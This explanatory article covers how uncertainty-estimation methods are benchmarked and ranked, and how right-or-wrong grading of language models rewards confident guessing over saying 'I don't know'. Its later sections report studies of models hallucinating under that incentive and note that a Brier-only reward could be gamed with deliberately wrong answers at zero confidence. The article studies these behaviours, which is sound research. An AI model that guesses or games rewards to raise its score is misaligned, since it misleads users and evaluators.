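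The company can assemble the questions by following *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. The first step is to write down who will use the system, what ability the test should measure, and what must appear in every question or vary between questions. Six social workers helped refine such a description for a chatbot they use in schools. One of the framework's measures, coverage, is whether each relevant group of cases has enough examples. The company might distinguish four types of question: those its help pages answer, those that omit a necessary detail such as the plan, those nobody can answer from the help pages, and those that require a change to an account. With three plans, that makes 12 groups, so 50 questions per group gives a test set of 600.

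If some groups of questions are rare in practice, the company should weight the results by how often each group occurs. Staff then mark the assistant's answers. When a question doesn't say which plan the customer has, the assistant should ask, and a confident answer about the wrong plan counts as an error. The company should report the results for these questions separately, since a method could fail on them and still have a good average.

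The company should set the threshold for flagging answers on older questions and test it on newer ones, preferably from after a price change. Suppose 120 of the 600 answers are wrong, a check costs 1 euro, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs 3 euros. Sending every answer unchecked costs 360 euros, and checking them all costs 600. A method that flags 150 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, costs 150 euros for the checks and 120 for the 40 missed errors, or 270 in total. If it still flags 150 answers after the price change but catches only 50 of the 120 errors, the total rises to 360 euros, the same as sending every answer unchecked.

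The price change is also likely to cause stable errors, because an assistant that relies on an outdated help page will give the old price every time. The company should therefore count the wrong answers among the 120 with the highest confidence. If there are none, the true error rate among such answers is probably below 2.5%. If several give the old price, raising the threshold won't help, and the company needs to correct the page.

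## Method rankings that change with the dataset

A company that compares uncertainty methods on its own labelled questions learns how they rank on those questions. Researchers who publish a ranking usually hope it holds on other datasets too. Bayesian deep learning is a good field for checking this, because its researchers have compared the same few methods for about ten years on photographs, medical images and small tables of numbers.

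Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian deep learning assigns a probability to each setting, called the posterior, and averages their predictions:

p(answer | input, data) = ∫ p(answer | input, weights) · p(weights | data) d(weights)

Where the settings give different predictions, the average is less confident. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training, runs the same input perhaps 100 times, and averages the results. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, while an ensemble of five takes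 about five times as much computation to train. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

### From small tables to eye screening

For years, researchers mostly tested these methods on regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive, where the task is to predict a number such as the strength of a concrete mix. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* that this habit distorted the field. The datasets have a few hundred or a few thousand examples with 4 to 16 input features each, and researchers typically fitted networks with a single layer of 50 units, so a method can do well even if it would be far too slow for a large network. Filos and colleagues wrote that methods that excel on these datasets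 often fail in medical and automotive applications.

One benchmark is based on screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A network classifies photographs of the retina by whether they show sight-threatening disease, and those with the most uncertain classifications go to a specialist. The benchmark has 35,126 images for training and validation and 53,576 for testing. A further test set comes from India and involves different equipment and patients.

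Filos and colleagues trained nine models per method. Without referral, all the methods were about equally accurate on the original test images (84.2% to 85.3%), so differences after referral come mainly from the uncertainty estimates. These are the wrong diagnoses per 1,000 images that the network keeps after it has referred half of them:

| Method | Original test images | Indian test images |
|---|---|---|
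| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76 | 129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87 | 159 |
| Deep ensemble | 101 | 157 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 119 | 189 |
| One network's own probability | 139 | 225 |
| Random referral | 152 | 231 |

Mean-field variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight separately. In an earlier comparison on the UCI datasets, Bui and colleagues (2016) ranked it well above dropout, with an average rank of 7.5 against dropout's 12.1, which was second to last. On the retina images, dropout did better than mean-field variational inference.

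The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. Filos and colleagues also print UCI results from a 2018 study by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which dropout has the better log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues had argued for stronger baselines, so dropout's low rank in 2016 may have come from poor tuning as much as from the datasets. The retina result does show that mean-field inference was a poor choice for this task, at least by accuracy, where it trailed by 3.2 percentage points, about two and a half times the standard error. Its AUROC for the diagnosis itself was only 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise.

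### Fifty training sets of each size

Even a careful comparison on one dataset usually relies on one training set, and another sample of the same size might have produced a different winner. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this effect by comparing six methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones that also appear in Filos and colleagues' UCI table. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each, and scored it on a fixed test set.

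Their main score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to predictions of a number:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most x, and the second term is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier penalty for the statement "the outcome will be at most x", and the integral adds up this penalty over every possible x. A lower CRPS is better. Suppose a model predicts a concrete strength of 40 and the true value is 42. If its prediction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the CRPS is 1.45. A standard deviation of 2 fits an error of 2 better and gives 1.20, while 8 is too wide and gives 2.07. A prediction of 40 with no spread gives 2, the size of the error.

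Zhan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores per method. In the model, each score is the sum of the method's true average, a training-set effect that is the same for all methods, and noise whose size depends on the method. They used the model to compute the probability that one method's true average is better than another's. The table gives this probability for dropout over deep ensembles.

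| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (energy use of buildings) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete (strength of mixes) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (motion of a robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (resistance of hulls) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the Energy data, the probability is 1.000 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200, so the evidence strongly favours dropout at one size and ensembles at the other. On Concrete, it is 0.450 with 200 examples, which favours neither method clearly. On Yacht, ensembles win clearly with 50 or more examples. A researcher would recommend dropout at every size after testing only on Kin8nm, but ensembles after testing only on Yacht.

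A probability can be near 0 or 1 even when the difference is small. On Energy with 200 examples, the average CRPS was 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for ensembles, a difference of about 5%. On Concrete with 100 or more examples, it hardly matters which of the two is better, because Bayes by Backprop (a form of mean-field inference) had a better average than either.

The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. With 50 synthetic examples, it ranked first of the six methods on NLL but fourth on CRPS. Zhan and colleagues had to convert its intervals into bell curves to compute either score, so this is not quite a fair test of the method. They prefer CRPS for small samples because it varied much less than NLL from one training set to the next.

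Some of the results may reflect the training settings more than the methods. On Kin8nm, the ensembles' CRPS worsened from 0.466 to 0.537 when the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, but a well-trained ensemble should not get worse with more data. Single networks were also so overconfident that, on most datasets, their 90% intervals contained almost none of the true values. Better-tuned ensembles might have won more often. The study also covers only regression with small networks and little data, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger networks or classification tasks.

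### How large a gap has to be

The probabilities in the table answer the question of which method is better on average over many training sets. Someone who reads a paper with one result per method needs to know something else, which is whether the same gap would show up if the experiment were run again. Zhan and colleagues' minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a new experiment would show in the right direction 80% of the time:

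MDD = z · √( V + σ_A² + σ_B² )

V is the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two averages. σ_A and σ_B measure how much each method's score varies from one training set to another. For 80%, z is 0.84. (The paper's appendix gives 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the results in its main text fit 0.84.)

On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout's average lead over ensembles was 0.015, below the minimum detectable difference of 0.021. Dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would have led in only 72% of new experiments with one training set each. Zhan and colleagues found that at least 200 examples were needed to reach 80%.

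On the Energy data with 200 examples, the standard deviations of the scores were 0.010 for dropout and 0.012 for ensembles. If we ignore V, which is small after 50 repetitions, the same calculation gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.013, but the gap was only 0.005. One new run of each method would put ensembles ahead about 63% of the time. With 50 examples, one run of each would put dropout ahead about 69% of the time. Training each method once at each size would therefore reproduce the full reversal less than half the time.

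To use the measure on a published ranking, a reader needs the gap between two methods and the spread of each method's scores over repeated training sets. If the gap is smaller than the minimum detectable difference, the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Averaging over k training sets divides the noise by √k, so about three training sets would be enough for the Energy comparison at 50 examples and about seven at 200. Fewer may be enough if both methods train on the same sets, because some of the variation is then shared and cancels out. If a paper doesn't report the spread, the reader can't do the calculation and has little reason to trust a narrow win.

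The measure covers only variation between training sets drawn from one source. Repeating the experiment on Kin8nm any number of times would not have shown that ensembles win on Yacht, so researchers have to test on more datasets.

### A competition to match a reference method

Researchers can also avoid the quirks of individual test sets by measuring how well a method approximates the Bayesian average it is supposed to compute. The NeurIPS BDL competition (2021), a Bayesian deep learning contest at a leading machine learning conference, took this approach. Its organisers argued that if approximate inference works correctly, "we can expect more reliable and accurate deployment" in many real settings.

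The reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, which draws many weight settings from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle. Given unlimited time, it produces exact samples. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) had made it work for modern networks by spreading the computation over 512 specialised chips. Their run on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. That is too much for practical use, but HMC may still be valuable as a standard for judging other methods.

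For classification, the competition used two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which the entry and HMC choose the same label. Total variation compares all the probabilities for an image:

total variation = ½ Σ | p_HMC(label) − p_entry(label) |

If HMC gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" and an entry gives 50% to each, the total variation is 0.2. Neither measure uses the true label, so an entry scores higher on agreement when it repeats HMC's mistakes than when it corrects them. The NeurIPS BDL competition's *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* page allowed entrants to use data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), but reminded them that the goal was to match HMC, which does not use it.

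The design of the NeurIPS BDL competition made it harder to tune a method to one test. According to the competition's *Getting Started* guide, entrants developed their methods against published HMC predictions and then had to apply them to new models and datasets. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report, reports hundreds of submissions and says that all the winners combined good weight settings from several distinct regions, as deep ensembles do.

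The order of the winners depended on the dataset. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), a later paper on the winning method, IVON, lists the scores. IVON's predictions matched HMC's on 78.7% of CIFAR-10 images, against 77.8% for the runner-up, but on a set of medical images the runner-up led by 89.0% to 88.4%. On the regression task, the third-place method beat the second-place method.

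HMC itself can also fail, which is a more serious problem. Izmailov and colleagues had already tested it on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels do not. The table includes SGLD and a cyclical version of SGHMC, two samplers that need less compute and use a small batch of data at a time.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images | Agreement with HMC, damaged images |
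|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

(HMC's own agreement score compares one HMC run with two others.) On damaged images, HMC was no more accurate than a single ordinary network and about six points less accurate than the ensemble. Among the three methods between them in the table, those that agreed more with HMC were less accurate. A competition that scored methods by their closeness to HMC on these images would have ranked cyclical SGHMC above SGLD, although SGLD got more of the labels right.

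Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) worked out why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the predictions and the training data contain no information about them. HMC therefore draws these weights at random from the prior, the distribution assumed before training. If noise later brightens a corner pixel, the network multiplies its value by a random weight and passes the result on. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so an ordinary network ignores the pixel.

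Black corners are the simplest example, but the same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs stays constant in training. On heavily pixelated photographs, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps the weights small in directions where the training data do not vary, and it made the Bayesian networks more robust.

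This remedy also suggests the best defence of the competition. HMC computed the Bayesian average accurately, so researchers could trace the fault to the prior. With a rough approximation, they could not have told a bad prior from a bad calculation. Closeness to HMC is therefore a sensible target for someone who studies inference. The organisers also inferred that methods closer to HMC would be more reliable in use, but this does not follow when the inputs can change.

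Later tests of the winning method, IVON, fit this reading. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* reports that IVON did best on CIFAR-10 images with light damage, but that SWAG, the basis of the runner-up's entry, was notably better on heavily damaged ones. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), written by the developers of a rival method, tested IVON on a tiny network with 83 weights and 200 training examples, and training broke down on 14 of 20 random starts. In the one run the paper illustrates in detail, however, IVON scored better than the rival method outside the range of the training data.

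### Simple baselines and separate kinds of uncertainty

Rankings of new methods also depend on the baseline they are compared with. The simplest way to detect a classifier's mistakes is the softmax baseline, which uses the probability that one ordinary network gives to its chosen label. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), by Jaeger and colleagues, compared it with the prevalent methods from several separate lines of research. None beat the baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure, and the results were inconsistent between datasets. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) came to the same conclusion on a wide range of medical images. It also found that methods that did well at calibration or at spotting unfamiliar inputs did not reliably do well at finding mistakes.

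Part of the apparent progress may come from a rounding error. Computers often store probabilities in a 32-bit format that can't distinguish numbers extremely close to 1 from 1 itself. If the top label's score exceeds that of the only other label by 18 logits in one image and by 25 in another, both probabilities round to exactly 1. The baseline then can't rank the two images, which worsens its results, and a new method that beats it may have no advantage over a correctly computed baseline. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers, or applying temperature scaling before converting logits to probabilities.

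A method can clearly beat the baseline on one dataset without doing so on every dataset, so these findings need not contradict the retina benchmark, where one network's own probability was barely better than random referral on the Indian images. Complex methods also did better in later work on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, found that ensembles were the most robust choice across tasks and settings. Averaging the predictions for altered copies of the same image, which takes less computation, often did well too. Kahl and colleagues add that how one combines thousands of pixel scores into a single score per image has a large effect, and that many comparisons neglect it. A simple average, for instance, depends heavily on how much of the picture the object fills.

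Rankings can also change with the task while the images stay the same. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet for several tasks, such as rejecting doubtful answers, spotting unfamiliar images and measuring ambiguity. They found that no existing approach provided a pair of scores in which one responds only to aleatoric uncertainty and the other only to epistemic uncertainty. They therefore recommend choosing a method for a specific task. On the general task of predicting whether an answer is right, they saw performance levelling off, with little difference between the top methods.

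Kahl and colleagues found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked on simulated images but not necessarily on real ones. Zhan and colleagues later warned that rankings from large benchmarks, including the ImageNet study, may not hold for users who have only a few hundred training examples.

### What a ranking can still tell a practitioner

Few benchmark papers let readers judge whether a difference in scores is real. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about 70 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so the share could be higher or lower among comparisons of uncertainty methods. These estimates and tests matter more as the leading systems' scores get closer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation,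 meaning that they could hardly distinguish the top models any more.

The value of a statistical test depends on which sources of variation it includes. The most common kind resamples the test questions to check whether the winner would still win on a slightly different set. It treats the trained models as fixed, so it would have missed the effect of the training set on the Energy data, and it doesn't test whether the ranking holds on other datasets. A ranking that holds over repeated training and several datasets is much stronger evidence than a small p-value from one test set.

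Large differences between methods tend to hold across datasets better than small ones. In the retina benchmark, dropout and deep ensembles changed order between the original and the Indian images, but both stayed ahead of mean-field inference, which stayed ahead of a single network's softmax probability. A clinic could safely use that result to draw up a shortlist. The clinic should keep the softmax baseline, since it needs no extra computation, and then compare the candidates on its own images.

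The ranking is less useful for deciding whether the top method is worth the expense. With half the images referred, the ensemble of dropout networks made 11 fewer errors per 1,000 than a single dropout network on the original images and 30 fewer on the Indian ones. A clinic that expects to change its cameras might find 30 fewer errors worth the expense of training several networks. But the standard error of that difference is about 20, so the clinic would need more repetitions before relying on it.

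## Grading that rewards guessing, and what models do when told the penalty

Most language-model benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no better than a confidently made-up answer. A clinic that refers doubtful images to a specialist, by contrast, treats a referral as better than a wrong diagnosis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and calls for new scoring rules on existing benchmarks. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests such a rule on four leading models.

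### Why guessing pays

If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, then under right-or-wrong grading it earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Ravikumar notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) that on MMLU, a popular test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing earns an average of 0.25 points per question by guessing.

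Kalai and colleagues asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table follow from their percentages.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per question, no penalty | 0.160 | 0.206 |
| Points per question, one point off for a wrong answer | −0.048 | −0.562 |

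o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, though it gives nearly four wrong answers for every right one. Deducting 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Deducting a full point would put both models below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them. o4-mini was more accurate because it guessed more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

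Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and a faulty repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

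Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, also reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly but states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

They trace many of the errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model will get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Better models would still need to abstain, because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes this point and adds that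 hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how strongly it influences developers. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers have worked, released GPT-5-mini although it scores below o4-mini on this measure, so the company evidently doesn't base every release decision on accuracy alone.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

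The remedy is an error penalty, the number of points that a wrong answer loses when a right one earns one point and an abstention earns none. With a penalty of k, answering earns p − (1 − p)k points on average. This is above zero when:

p > k / (k + 1)

With k = 1, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is 75% for k = 3, 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9. Ordinary grading uses k = 0, which sets the threshold at zero and rewards every guess.

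The company with the support assistant can work out its own penalty. Sending a right answer unchecked saves the 1 euro a check would cost. Sending a wrong one costs 3 euros but also saves the check, so the net loss is 2 euros. The penalty k is therefore 2 and the threshold is two thirds, as in the ten-answer example.

A grader can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is above t. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining therefore creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used the credit in their experiments because they find it easier to explain.

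### Stating the rule in the question

C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The public AA-Omniscience leaderboard already deducts points for wrong answers, but without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule might be that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. When there is no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess.

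Their reason is that the right amount of caution depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. If the question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to guess that too, and a low score may only mean that the model assumed a different penalty from the one the grader used.

They also want developers to add these rules to mainstream benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. Even if one did, a more cautious model that lost 5 points on each of nine accuracy benchmarks and gained 20 on the hallucination test would still score 25 points lower in total.

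Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safety measure on SimpleQA to see how scoring affects the case for using it. The model answers each question twice and compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the score without the measure and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, k = 0 | Rule not stated, k = 1 | Rule stated, k = 0 | Rule stated, k = 1 |
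|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the measure lowers every model's score because the models abstain on some questions they would have got right. With a penalty of 1, it raises every score whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive. Stating the rule also helps because the models adjust to it. Without the measure, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentions the penalty.

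The gains in the column for a stated rule with no penalty are less informative because that column tests a different procedure from the other three. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they adjusted too little when the penalty was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safety measure, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

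### Ten models and penalties of up to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models adjusted even less to the penalty. They gave ten models questions from HLE, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). The prompt stated a penalty between 0.1 and 100 for wrong answers and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence. The models almost never abstained, and their abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

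The models' stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't alter the chance that an answer is right. The fault lay in how the models decided whether to answer, so Wang and colleagues made that decision for them. They kept an answer only if its stated confidence reached k/(k + 1) and counted it as an abstention otherwise. The table shows some of the results on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by k + 1, which makes different penalties comparable.

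| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold applied outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models' scores rose, by 0.31 to 0.69, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its confidence was low enough that the threshold rejected nearly all its answers. Qwen3-Next remained far below zero because it was too confident, so many of its wrong answers passed the threshold. An outside threshold corrects a model's failure to act on its confidence, but doesn't make that confidence more accurate.

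The results were more encouraging on GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate. Averaged over all penalties, the outside threshold raised every model's score by 0.02 to 0.16, leaving nine of the ten above zero.

Several differences could explain why these models adjusted less than those in the *Nature* study. Most of these models were smaller or cheaper versions. The prompt also gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold, while Kalai and colleagues stated it. They found similar scores in a small trial that stated penalties instead of abstention credits, so the choice between the two is probably not the main cause.

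### Rewards for abstaining and other changes to the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got models to abstain much more often by changing only the prompt. The new prompt contains a request for a confidence figure, the scoring rule, and five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, which means p is above 70%.

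These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Share answered, plain prompt | Share answered, *I-CALM* | Errors among answers, plain prompt | Errors among answers, *I-CALM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.6% | 44.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 51.5% |

If a model answered only when its true chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers should be wrong. All three models had error rates above 30%, Llama by a wide margin. The prompt made them more careful, but they did not follow the payoffs exactly.

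In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty from 1 to 100. The share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. With that reward, a model that maximised its points would never answer, because a right answer earns only 1. GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It seems to have treated the large reward as a general cue for caution, without calculating the best strategy.

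Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a threshold applied outside the model to its stated confidence, set so that each model answered the same share of questions under both methods. The threshold let through fewer errors with GPT-5 mini (32.3% against 35.5%), slightly more with Gemini (33.0% against 32.2%) and more with Llama (57.1% against 51.5%). At equal coverage, moving the decision outside the model did not consistently reduce errors, but it lets the company choose the threshold and know that the software will apply it.

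### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model may abstain more because of the prompt's wording, not because it is following the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two effects by testing 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 trivia and PopQA questions.

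| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so the models answered slightly more often as the rule got stricter. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were following the rule.

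With the line, nine in ten questions were already declined, so abstention had little room to rise. Without it, abstention had plenty of room but still didn't rise. One model version made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions, declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. The average across versions was 13.5%.

Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold to a probability they were given. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give that answer. With a stated probability of 80%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't be the only problem, although some models' decisions depended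 about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

For comparison, Moon applied the threshold outside the models, to the probability that a model gave to its answer being correct, rescaled with labelled answers to match observed accuracy. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. With the added line in the prompt, the models answered 7% with 82% accuracy. Under the matching penalty of 1, the external threshold scored about 0.18 points per question and the added line about 0.05. At a threshold of 75%, the two methods were too close to separate.

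The advantage depended on suitable labels. When Moon fitted the confidence rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the outside threshold of 75% did worse than always abstaining. Bakman and colleagues' thresholds had also failed to transfer between datasets.

These models are small, and eight others of up to 32 billion parameters responded only a little more, with changes of −0.6 to +4.8 points when the line was added. The *Nature* study suggests that leading models do better. Moon's results are still a good reason to test any model at several stated thresholds before concluding that it follows them.

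### Training on a confidence score

Training can create the same incentive to guess. Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Ravikumar cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though the study compared only two pairs of models for this figure.

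Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, replaced this reward with one that includes the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when the model states the true probability, which leaves p². Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

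The formula needs its first y because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with negative log-likelihood would cause a similar problem, even with the first y in place. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

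Training on this reward prepares the model's stated confidence for every error penalty at once. To see why, suppose a grader draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and accepts an answer only if its stated confidence q is above t. An accepted right answer earns 1 − t, an accepted wrong one loses t, and a rejected one earns nothing. If we rescale the scores so that a right answer earns 1, the penalty for a wrong one is t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds, the original scores are q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the reward above.

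Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which made the answers to many questions uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and science.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other data | ECE | AUROC |
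|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

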